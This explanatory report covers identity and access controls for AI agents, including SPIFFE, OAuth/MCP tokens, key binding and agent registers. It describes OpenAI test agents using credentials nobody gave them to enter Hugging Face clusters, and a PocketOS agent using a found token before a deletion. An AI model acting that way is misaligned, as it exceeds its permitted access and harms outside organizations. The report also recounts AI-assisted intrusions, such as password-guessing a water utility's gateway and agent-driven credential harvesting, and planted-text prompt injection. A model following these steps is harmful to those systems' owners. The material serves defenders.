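The utility provides water and drainage services to the Monterrey metropolitan area. The intruder compromised its office network in January 2026 and had Claude find out what was on it. Claude came across a server running a vNode gateway, which passes data between the office network and the operational technology (the computers that monitor and control physical equipment). According to Dragos, the intruder had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude identified the gateway from its web page and picked it as a promising target.

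A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, prepared lists of default passwords and ones specific to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the intruder had entered the operational systems.

As far as the evidence shows, a password that was not on the lists stopped the intruder. Dragos credits no other safeguard. On the graph, no arrow led to the gateway from anything the intruder held or could guess, so the intruder's reach ended at the office network. There would have been an arrow if someone had left the manufacturer's password in place or reused one the intruder had already collected. The intruder would then have been inside software with some control over water infrastructure, though entering the gateway would not necessarily have let the intruder operate a pump.

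An ordinary precaution worked against an attacker with a capable AI, which agrees with Dragos's finding that the campaign used publicly known techniques and that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems. But one password is little protection for a city's water, because an intruder who guesses or finds it faces no other barrier. Dragos concludes that prevention alone is increasingly insufficient and that utilities must also watch their networks for intruders. It sells products for doing that, but the case supports the advice reasonably well.

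Dragos also reports that the AI identified the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, and that developing tools took hours instead of the traditional days or weeks. This comparison is an expert estimate, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. If it is even roughly right, defenders have much less time between the first break-in and the first attempt on something important.

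### Google's six-hour case

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a faster case, in which an attacker used AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, suspect a financial motive. The attacker had broken into an organization's cloud infrastructure and then set up a group of agents using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents collected the credentials and solved technical problems without an operator.

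It is not quite clear what the six hours cover. In SiliconANGLE's account, the break-in came first and the harvest afterwards. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the break-in in the six hours, along with the planning, building and harvesting. If the six hours began after the break-in, the intruder might already have been inside for days, and defenders would have had more time to notice.

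Either way, the agents collected the credentials very quickly. If "thousands" means only 2,000, they took one every 11 seconds on average. A security team that replaces exposed passwords on the next working day would have been too late to prevent the theft. It might still have prevented the passwords from being used, because a thief who plans to sell credentials or sort through them later gains nothing from ones that no longer work. Tokens that expire within an hour would have become useless without anyone having to replace them.

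The number of stolen credentials is a poor guide to the harm, however. A thousand customers' passwords for one website expose a thousand accounts but give the thief access to only one more system, while one cloud administrator's key might give access to several hundred. To estimate the damage, an investigator needs to know which systems accepted the credentials and what further credentials those systems contained.

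Google's case and the Mexican breach are also hard to compare directly, because the Mexican breach was a seven-week campaign against nine organizations and Google's case was a single six-hour operation. It is more useful to compare how much a person had to do. The Mexican operator wrote more than a thousand prompts, while the agents in Google's case apparently ran from prepared instructions. In a follow-up dated 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompting to autonomous groups of agents. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told ITPro that one can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. That is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, but it isn't a measurement of how many attackers use AI.

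### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used exposed credentials to get into outside services while trying to solve a set of evaluation tasks. One of these services was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There the agents obtained cloud and cluster credentials and entered several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. The Record also reports that the agents harvested credentials and then moved across internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

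As at PocketOS, the agents were pursuing an assigned task and used credentials nobody had given them for it. As in Mexico, what they found in one system helped them get into the next. The agents weren't Hugging Face's, and it didn't know they existed, so it couldn't have limited the spread by choosing better permissions for them. It could only have done so by limiting what an intruder would find once inside.

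Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the compromise took place between 11 and 13 July, but its staff noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials they had found, and on the 20th concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Replacing a credential ends the access it gives, but the agents had finished using these a week earlier.

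## Giving an agent its own identity, owner and end date

Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. A company can usually find out faster whether the agents it runs caused an intrusion, provided each one logs in under its own name and somebody is responsible for it.

### Three ways for an agent to log in

Suppose the report agent mails the manager's report to Bob instead of Alice, and a security officer has to find out what happened and prevent a repeat. The agent may have logged in as the manager, used a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that it shares with a backup job and an invoice agent, or used its own identity and acted for the manager by delegation.

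| Arrangement | What the mail log records | What the officer can switch off | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs in as the manager | The manager mailed Bob | The manager's account | The manager |
| Agent shares a service account | "office-automation" mailed Bob | The service account | The backup job and the invoice agent |
| Agent has its own identity and acts for a named user | "report-agent" mailed Bob for the manager | The agent, or only its permission to act for her | Nobody, unless other people use the agent too |

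With the first arrangement, the officer cannot tell from the log whether the manager sent the mail herself. NIST considers this especially serious for payments and health records, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards. With the shared account, the officer has to investigate three programs without a person to ask.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a worse, hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered supplier bank details. The evidence is spread across chat records, pieces of prompts and tool logs, and the auditors can't work out what happened from any one of them. Giving the agent its own identity would have shortened the investigation and let the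 team stop the agent without stopping whatever else used the account. It would not have prevented any of those orders, because the agent's permissions would have been just as broad.

The third arrangement requires two proofs, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online logins. The agent must prove which software it is, and the user must log in and approve the permissions she is delegating. This works less well when an agent serves a whole team. If the report agent answers requests in a group chat, its users may have different permissions, and South found no popular protocol for this. Agents that operate a web browser are also difficult to control, because they click through pages in the user's session and bypass the controls built for programs. The website may then identify only the manager, even if her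 company has given the agent its own identity.

### Proving an identity without a stored secret

If the report agent proves its identity with an API key in a configuration file, anyone who copies the key can impersonate the agent, and the log will attribute the thief's actions to the agent. Workload identity avoids the stored key because the platform confirms the identity of the workload, which is the program running on it.

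Booth and colleagues name SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, as one way to do this for AI agents. SPIRE is software that puts the framework into practice. The report agent would get its identity in six steps:

1. An administrator records a rule: a program that runs from a particular software package, under a particular account, on the company's machines is "report-agent".
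2. Each machine proves to a central SPIRE server that it belongs to the company, for example with a statement from the cloud provider. The machine also runs a small SPIRE helper program.
3. The report agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request, which account it runs under and which package it came from. Engineers call this check attestation.
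5. If the answers match the rule, the agent receives a signed identity document with its name on it and a matching secret key. By default the document expires after an hour, and the helper replaces it before then.
6. The agent presents the document to the file store, which checks the signature and makes the agent prove that it holds the key.

This method doesn't require a long-lived secret on disk, so another agent searching the files would find nothing like the PocketOS token. A short-lived document also suits programs that start and stop often. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for only minutes and act for several people within one task.

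The document identifies the program but not the manager. To act for her, the agent still needs an access token from an authorization server, which checks the request before issuing the token. Some services accept only API keys, so for those the agent again needs a stored secret.

SPIFFE also moves the trust to the platform, so someone who takes over the machine can obtain any identity meant for programs on it. If the rule covers everything in the agent's package, a command the agent runs because of planted text may get the same identity as the agent. On the manager's laptop, the operating system may be able to report only that a program is running under her account. NIST notes that local agents are harder to list centrally and that they encourage people to keep fixed credentials in files.

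An identity is only as reliable as the check behind it. For this reason, South criticizes an early feature of MCP that let any program register with a server and receive credentials. The feature made connecting easy but created large numbers of anonymous clients, because nobody had established what each identifier belonged to.

### Agents that nobody switched off

Companies often stop using an agent but forget to withdraw its access. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports figures from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had no recorded run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had none in the previous 180 days.

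Some of these agents were probably waiting for their next job. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts is idle for about three months at a time, so it can count as dormant at 60 days even though nobody has forgotten it. It should not count as dormant at 180 days, so the 180-day figure of 44% is the better estimate of abandoned agents. That figure still includes any agents that run once a year, and it depends on records from before the study, which lasted only 12 weeks (84 days).

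The sample may not be typical either. Arrakis studied its own customers, and companies that buy security products might have more agents than others, or take more care of them. The figures are still worrying, because even if the true share of abandoned agents were half of Arrakis's 180-day figure, more than one enabled agent in five would have no current use.

An idle agent can still be a risk. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when a message arrives, without checking who sent it. If "dormant" refers to the 60-day group, about 19% of all enabled agents were both idle and could be started from outside the company. An outsider who starts one doesn't need to steal its credentials, because the agent uses them itself. Separately, 19% of agents had never-expiring keys or tokens in their configurations. An intruder who reads such a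 configuration can use the key or token elsewhere.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says the neglect occurs because "in most companies nobody owns it". Someone will usually notice when an employee leaves, because the salary stops, but an agent that has stopped running may cost almost nothing, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

### What a register of agents must hold

A register gives each agent an owner and gives the company a list to check. Suppose the manager now wants her report every Friday until the end of March. The entry might look like this:

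| Field | Entry for the report agent | Problem if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | report-agent | Nobody can match log entries to the agent |
| Owner | The manager | Nobody decides when to remove it |
| Purpose | Draft a weekly report and mail it to Alice | A reviewer cannot tell which permissions are excessive |
| Systems and permissions | File store: read one folder. Mail service: send to Alice | Whoever removes the agent may overlook an account |
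| Schedule | Fridays | A forgotten agent looks like one waiting for its next run |
| Version | Current model, instructions and tools | An investigator cannot tell what was running on a given day |
| End date | 31 March 2027 | Access continues until somebody remembers it |

Infosys's list of register fields includes the agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk level. ABT Labs adds an accountable executive and a status (active, suspended or decommissioned), and would refuse credentials to any agent without an entry. That rule matters more than the exact fields, because teams in a hurry will otherwise skip the register. But ABT Labs' list has no end date, so an agent stays active until someone changes its status.

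With an end date, the agent stops on 31 March unless the manager renews it, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults deny access unless someone has granted it. A useful agent will occasionally stop because its owner missed a reminder. An owner with 50 agents may also renew them all without checking them, so the renewal form should at least show when each one last ran.

Companies already have a routine for employees who join, change jobs and leave. Tech Jack Solutions adapts it to agents, which programs can create or copy without the personnel department knowing. The register has to distinguish an agent's owner from the people it acts for. If Alice also uses the manager's report agent and then leaves, the company should cancel the agent's permission to act for her but can keep the agent running for the manager. If the manager leaves, the company has to shut the agent down or find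 it a new owner, who should review its permissions before accepting it.

An administrator must remove the agent in the right order, first disabling its schedule and any webhooks so that nothing can restart it, then stopping any copy still running. Next, the administrator deletes the SPIRE rule, so the agent gets no new identity documents, and withdraws its permission to act for the manager. The file store and the mail service must also close their own accounts for the agent. They can receive that instruction automatically through SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts across systems. South recommends SCIM for managing companies' agents, though it helps only with services that support it.

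If the agent ever held a fixed API key, the administrator has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because closing the agent's account elsewhere may leave the key working. Access tokens may also keep working until they expire. The administrator should mark the agent's register entry as retired rather than delete it, and nobody should reuse the agent's name. Otherwise, an investigator reading last year's log might blame a new agent for what an old one did.

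### NIST's project and the OpenID Foundation's paper

NIST has been working on these problems publicly since February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposes a project rather than a standard. The center would build example systems in its laboratories from commercial products, then publish a guide to reproducing them. Possible cases include agents for office work, security and software development. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which are one of the harder problems.

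Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, and whether the identity should belong to particular hardware, software or an organization. They also ask how to keep logs that nobody can alter, and how to limit the damage from a successful prompt injection.

The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August post on poor identity practices draws on those responses and criticizes five habits: sharing credentials with agents, using fixed or long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts and relying too much on human approval. People who receive constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading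 them. Attackers already exploit the same weakness by sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one.

NIST mainly recommends that companies give every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The post's advice is more tentative for consumers, whose agents a company cannot manage and may not be able to tell from people. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials linked to their users, but the work is at an early stage.

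The project has moved slowly since. NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens in September, and the sequel on design principles promised in the August post, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as a planned one. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments" and announces a summary of the comments received. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper has "AI".) The center is accepting comments as it publishes material and has not set another deadline. A company that wants a tested NIST design for its agents will therefore have to wait.

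The OpenID Foundation's paper is four months older than NIST's and goes further in separating what already works from what doesn't. South judges that OAuth works well when one organization controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and the user is present. The manager's weekly report mostly fits that description, though she may not be present when it runs. OAuth may fall short when an agent crosses between organizations, works unattended for long periods or serves several users at once. In March 2026, a group of the foundation's members sent NIST the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) as part of a separate inquiry into agent security.

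### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Some respondents to NIST want more than an extension of existing standards. Aegis Labs (2026) argues that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from humans and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. SpruceID, which sells digital identity systems, also calls agents a new class of digital actor. It argues that current uses of OAuth for agents will not scale because they rely heavily on a person approving each interaction. SpruceID proposes giving each agent a lasting identity tied to its organization and issuing short-lived permissions for each task.

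The argument for existing standards is that an agent is a client program. The report agent requests a file from the file store, and South argues that the principles for any other client program apply to it equally. NIST takes much the same view and points to OAuth and SPIFFE as existing foundations. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarizes, describes agents as an evolution of AI. South also warns that if each vendor creates its own identity system, developers will have to build the same connections repeatedly, and each system will have its own weaknesses.

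The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. SpruceID wants to build on existing digital credential formats, including the mobile driving licence format. NIST agrees that agents need their own identifiers and says that current standards will have to evolve. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of filings in NIST's separate security inquiry, the consensus is that the agency's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

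The main disagreement is about agents that work across organizations. Suppose the report agent has to fetch figures from a supplier. The supplier can check a signature from the manager's company, but it must also trust that the company attests its programs properly, protects its signing keys and removes old agents. A commenter from the company Hushmesh makes this objection under NIST's August post, and argues that such hidden dependencies add up when agents from many organizations work together. The problem is real, but it doesn't quite show that agents need a new architecture, as Hushmesh concludes, because the supplier could demand evidence of those practices within existing standards.

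Existing standards seem sufficient to begin with for agents inside one company, and waiting for a new class of identity is a poor reason to share passwords. The case for a new class is stronger when agents work across organizations, but so far it rests on arguments from companies, most of which sell the proposed solution. SpruceID has suggested a fair test, in which NIST would build both designs and compare their security, cost and ability to scale.

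A lasting identity also puts privacy at risk. SpruceID wants to trace every agent back to a legally responsible person. Flanagan (2026) worries in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that services could use the same information to connect a person's activities. Someone might use one agent to look for a new job, manage an illness and plan for retirement. If the agent shows every website the same identifier, the sites could combine their records and learn things that none of them needed to know. Flanagan points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The agent could show each service a different identifier that only its operator could link to the others, but investigators would then need the operator's help.

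### What a name in the log cannot establish

Suppose the report agent has its own identity, a current register entry and permission to send mail for the manager. Someone plants a line in the shared folder telling the agent to copy the report to Bob, and it does. The log correctly records that "report-agent" mailed Bob on the manager's behalf. Every signature is valid, and the entry would look the same if she had asked for the copy. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares agent identity to knowing who is at the door, which doesn't settle whether to open it.

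Attestation doesn't help here because it checks the program, not the text the program reads. To find the planted line, the investigator needs a record of what the agent had read before it sent the email. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the sources of prompts and other input to help assess risks and decide what an agent may do, and an investigator could use the same information. A full record would contain much of the shared folder's contents, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the folder. Even a complete record would show only that the agent read the line and then emailed Bob. The investigator would have to infer that the line caused the email, though that would be easy in this case.

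There is also no agreement on when a changed agent stops being the same agent. Flanagan reports that participants at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed how loosely OAuth's identifiers distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. An AI agent complicates this further because its behaviour depends on parts that can change separately. For example, the report agent's program may send its prompts to a model at another company. If that company replaces the model, the program on the manager's machines is unchanged, so SPIRE will issue the same identity as before.

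In Qu and colleagues' coding tests, the software around a model strongly affected how often it overstepped, so replacing that software can produce an agent that oversteps much more often. If the new version keeps the old identity, it also inherits permissions that somebody approved for the old version. But if every edit to the instructions creates a new identity, the manager must approve her report agent again whenever she corrects a typo, and its history is split across dozens of identities.

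A workable compromise is to keep the name and record the version with each action. The company can then require a new review when the model or the tools change, but not for small edits to the instructions. Someone still has to decide which edits are small, since even a one-word change, such as deleting "only" from "send only to Alice", can remove a restriction.

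## Limiting what one token can do: destination, scope, lifetime and holder

The mail service uses the report agent's identity to recognize which program is calling, and the agent's access token to determine what that program may do. A well-made token works at only one service, permits only certain operations, expires soon and is useless to anyone who copies it. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 provides for all of these limits except the last.

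### How the report agent gets a token

Suppose the company's file store is a remote MCP server that the agent has never used. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specifies the steps required before the agent can read the folder, and *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a similar request from start to finish. The ordinary software around the model handles all of these steps, so the model never needs to see the token.

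1. The agent asks the file store for the folder without sending a token. The file store refuses, and its reply gives the address of a public description of the server. The reply should also name the scope the request requires.
2. The agent reads the description, which lists the authorization servers the file store trusts. It picks one and looks up where to send its requests. Engineers call these lookups discovery.
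3. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server. Its identifier is normally a web address where the authorization server finds a short document about the program.
4. The agent generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's login page in the manager's browser. The request contains a hash of the secret (a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original), the scope the agent wants and a "resource" parameter, which names the file store as the token's destination.
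5. The manager logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code and the authorization server's own name. The agent compares the name with the server it picked in step 2.
7. The agent sends the authorization server the code, the original secret and the resource parameter again, and receives an access token.
8. The agent repeats its first request with the token attached. The file store checks the token and returns the list of files.

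The secret in step 4 protects the code in step 6. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token without the secret, and only the secret's hash has passed through the browser. This method is called PKCE, and the agent must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support it.

Since the July revision, the agent must check the name in step 6 whenever the authorization server sends one. This check prevents a mix-up attack, in which a dishonest authorization server tricks the agent into handing over a code that came from an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the agent would hand over the secret as well. But the specification still only recommends that authorization servers send their names, so an agent remains exposed when an honest server omits its name.

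The web address in step 3 replaces the open registration feature that South criticized, which the specification now keeps only for compatibility with older systems. The new method shows who publishes the program but not which program is running on the manager's laptop. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, another program on the same machine can present the agent's web address as its own and receive the code. The login page would show the real agent's name, so the manager would have little reason to be suspicious.

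To mail the report, the agent goes through the same steps with the mail service and gets a second token.

### What the token contains

Many authorization servers issue tokens in a standard format, a list of named values followed by a digital signature. The file store can check the signature without contacting the authorization server, and the check fails if someone has edited a value. The table shows an invented token for reading the folder, with names simplified. Real tokens usually identify services by their full web addresses and give times in seconds.

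| Field | Value | What the file store does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | company-login | Rejects the token unless it trusts this authorization server |
| Subject (sub) | manager | Looks up which files she may read |
| Client (client_id) | report-agent | Records which program made the request |
| Audience (aud) | file-store | Rejects the token if this names another service |
| Scope (scope) | files:read | Refuses to change or delete anything |
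| Issued at (iat) | 4 December 2026, 09:00 | Can tell how old the token is |
| Expiry (exp) | 4 December 2026, 09:15 | Rejects the token from this time on |
| Key confirmation (cnf) | Hash of the agent's public key | Demands proof that the sender holds the matching secret key |

The last field is optional, and a token obtained by the steps above would normally lack it. The token also doesn't mention the shared folder. The manager wanted the agent to read one folder, but the authorization server turned this into permission to read files.

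### Audience: where the token works

Suppose the manager has also connected her agent to a translation service whose operator is dishonest. The agent has to send the service a token with every request. If the token doesn't name an audience, the operator could present it to the file store, which trusts the same authorization server and might accept it. Dissanayaka calls this kind of confusion the most common exploit in live systems. When the token names the translation service as its audience, the file store rejects it, so in the graph of an intruder's reach the token has an arrow to only one system.

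The audience check is also why an MCP server must not forward a token it has received. Suppose the file store keeps its documents with an outside storage provider. If it passed the agent's token along, the provider would have to accept tokens meant for a different service, and a thief who got such a token from either company could use it at both.

*Security Best Practices* adds that the agent could take its token straight to the storage provider and bypass any limits the file store applies, such as a maximum number of requests. The provider's log might also attribute the file store's requests to somebody else. The file store therefore must get its own token for the storage provider. Token exchange, which the next section explains, can keep the manager's name attached to that token.

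A token's audience doesn't stop anyone from misusing the token at the service the audience names. Someone who copies the agent's file-store token can read files with it, and a mail token with the right audience still works for sending a message to Bob.

The limit also depends on the authorization server. The agent must always send the resource parameter, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that this binds the token only if the authorization server supports it. A server that ignores the parameter may issue a token with a broad audience or none. A file store that checks the audience strictly would then reject the token, while one that doesn't would accept it. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server return the destination with the token, so the agent can detect such failures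 before using it.

The specification has required both the resource parameter and the server's check since June 2025. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that developers still widely omit them. An earlier OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), says that restricting tokens by audience had proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and recommends binding them to a key instead.

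### Scope: what the token permits

If the agent tries to delete a file because it misunderstood its task or followed an instruction in a document, the file store refuses because the token's only scope is "files:read". A scope limits the harm an agent can do at the service the token is meant for, which an audience does not.

When the file store first refuses a request, it should name the scopes the agent needs, but it doesn't have to. If it names none, the specification tells the agent to request every scope on the server's public list. *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose program can't know which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent page. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the same document describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does that and also fails to name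 the required scopes, the agent requests every possible scope. The only remaining safeguard is the manager's attention to the consent page, and NIST has warned that people readily click "allow".

An agent whose token is too narrow can request more access through step-up authorization. Suppose the manager wants a copy of the report saved in the shared folder. The agent tries to save it, and the file store returns an insufficient-scope error that lists "files:write" as required. The agent sends the manager back to the authorization server to approve the addition, gets a new token and tries again. This process lets an agent start with very little access and leaves a record of every increase.

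A drawback of step-up is that permissions accumulate. When the agent asks for "files:write", the request should also include every scope it asked for before. Otherwise the new token would lack "files:read", and the agent would have to ask the manager again when it next opened a file. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists this rule among the points that the July revision clarified. The rule makes sense for a single task, but the specification has no rule for when the agent should give up a scope. Even if the manager wanted a copy saved only once, the agent could still have write access in March.

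Planted text can also trigger a step-up request. If the agent follows an instruction in one of the folder's documents to overwrite a spreadsheet, the manager sees the same consent page as if she had requested the change herself. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth can show that she approved the permission, but not that the agent should have sought it.

Scopes often allow more than the task needs, as the general mail token showed. "Files:read" usually covers every file the manager can read. Defining a separate scope for each folder would give a company with 10,000 folders 10,000 scopes, and few people would read the consent page. Instead, the server can check the token and then apply its own rules, such as letting report-agent write only to Alice. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the token's scopes alone as another common mistake. Somebody still has to work out which permissions the task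 needs.

### Lifetime: how long a stolen token works

The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't say how short. The benefit is easy to calculate. Let L be the token's lifetime, and suppose that a theft is equally likely at any moment t between 0 and L. The thief can use the token for the remaining time, L − t. The average is

(1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A stolen token therefore works for half its lifetime on average.

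| Lifetime | Average time left after theft | Chance that it still works six hours after theft |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.7% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 75% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 0% |

Cutting a token's lifetime from 90 days to 15 minutes makes the average time a thief can use it 8,640 times shorter. The last column uses six hours because the credential theft in Google's case took about that long.

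The assumption about timing sometimes overstates the risk. If a thief copies a year of logs containing 15-minute tokens, only those issued in the last 15 minutes still work. But the assumption understates the risk from an intruder who stays on the agent's machine and can copy each new token as it arrives.

A short token lifetime would probably have saved PocketOS. If the token in the unrelated file had expired after 15 minutes, it would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found it.

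### Refresh tokens and fast agents

An agent whose access token expires every 15 minutes cannot ask the manager to log in again each time, especially on Fridays, when she is away. The authorization server can therefore also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. The July revision explains how an agent can request a refresh token, although the server does not have to issue one.

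Anyone who steals a usable refresh token can obtain new access tokens for as long as it works, so the 15-minute limit no longer protects much. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the thief has 45 days on average, as in the first row of the table. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so the dishonest translation service never receives it. But an intruder on the manager's laptop may well find it in the same file as the access token.

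For programs that can't keep a permanent secret, such as most programs on a user's laptop, the specification requires the authorization server to rotate refresh tokens. Each time the agent uses one, it gets a replacement and the old one stops working. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the agent's next attempt fails, and the authorization server can detect that two parties have tried to use the same token. It can then cancel the whole series. But the thief keeps access until the agent's next attempt, which may be a week away if the agent runs only on Fridays.

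A short lifetime also does little against damage that takes only seconds. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A thief who steals a 15-minute token has 7.5 minutes left on average, which is enough time for 50 such deletions. Expiry also offers no protection against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent that is deleting the wrong files when its token expires will refresh the token and continue.

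### Binding a token to its holder's key

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is one way to turn a bearer token into a client-bound one, which works only together with the program's secret key. Fett and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret one.
2. When the agent requests an access token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, containing the public key. The authorization server puts a hash of that key into the token, as in the last row of the sample.
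3. For each request to the file store, the agent signs a new proof. It contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The file store checks the signature, compares the key with the hash in the token and makes sure that the proof is recent and matches the request.

A thief who finds the token and an old proof in a log can't use them, because the proof has expired. Binding also stops the dishonest translation service from using the agent's token at the file store, even if the file store doesn't check the token's audience, because the service can't sign a proof for the file store's address.

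Mutual TLS achieves much the same result at the connection level. The agent presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the authorization server ties the token to that certificate. Fett and colleagues designed DPoP for programs that can't easily do this, such as applications that run in a web browser.

Key binding does not stop an attacker who can make the agent send the request. If the attacker plants an instruction to mail the report to Bob, the agent sends a correctly signed request. The proof covers the type of request and the address of the mail service, but not the message or its recipient. An intruder who can run code inside the agent's program can also sign proofs there. If the secret key is in an ordinary file next to the token, the intruder can copy both. Special hardware or protected storage can prevent copying, but the intruder could still use the key from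 inside the program.

An intruder may sign proofs dated in the future and take them away to use later. To prevent this, the file store can require each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently issued.

Binding also works only if the receiving server checks the binding. Fett and colleagues expect a server that doesn't support DPoP to accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and that a security standard for open banking accepts it as one of two ways to bind a token.

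MCP is well behind on key-bound tokens. Its July specification requires agents to send their tokens in the bearer format, and its list of supporting standards includes neither DPoP nor mutual TLS. WorkOS also writes that MCP recommends key-bound tokens, but at most MCP inherits that recommendation from OAuth 2.1, whose security advice it tells developers to follow.

A partial version requires changes only to the agent's program and the authorization server, not to the MCP servers. DPoP lets an authorization server bind only the refresh token, the credential that lasts longest, to the agent's key and issue ordinary access tokens. A thief who copied both tokens could use the access token for a few minutes but couldn't renew it without the key.

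### Cancelling a token before it expires

Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires. If the manager discovers at 09:05 that someone has copied the sample token, she can ask the administrator to revoke it. The authorization server will mark it as cancelled at once, but the file store may keep accepting it until 09:15, because it checks the signature and expiry time without querying the authorization server. Dissanayaka advises servers to check a token again on every request. This catches an expired token immediately, but it catches a revoked one only if the check includes a query to the authorization server.

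OAuth has a standard way to make such a query, called token introspection. The file store sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is still active. If the file store does this for every request, revocation takes effect almost immediately. But every request then takes longer, and the file store stops working whenever the authorization server does. As a compromise, the file store can cache each answer for, say, one minute, so revocation takes effect within about a minute.

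Without introspection, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. If the administrator revokes it at a random moment, the delay averages half the token's lifetime (L/2), by the same calculation as for theft. Short-lived tokens therefore make introspection less necessary. With a 90-day token, a file store that doesn't use introspection could keep accepting the token for weeks after it was revoked.

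The administrator must revoke the refresh token too, or the thief can use it to get a new access token. Somebody also has to notice the theft in time, which nobody did at Hugging Face.

### Letting the employer decide

So far the manager has approved each connection herself. A company with 2,000 employees may not want each of them to decide which services an agent can use. The extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the central service through which employees log in to their work accounts. MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026.

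The manager logs in to the agent's program through the identity provider, which returns a signed statement of who she is. To reach the file store, the agent sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access. The identity provider checks her groups, her role and the company's rules, and issues a second signed document only if they allow the connection. This document is addressed to the file store's authorization server, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The manager sees no consent page for the file store. Atlassian, whose services support the extension, points out that the service's own authorization server still controls the access tokens.

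This lets an administrator see all the connections in one place and change them when someone moves to another department. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* adds that administrators can require a service to accept connections only through the identity provider, which prevents an employee from accidentally linking a personal account to a work tool.

The extension's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, states that removing an employee's access takes effect immediately. That is true of new tokens, but Anthropic's description implies that existing tokens work until they expire, since it recommends shorter lifetimes so that a former employee's access doesn't linger. Refresh tokens could make the delay much longer, because the agent could renew its access without going back to the identity provider. A proposed addition to MCP's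 Java software, prachi-okta's *feat* (2026), ignores refresh tokens for this reason.

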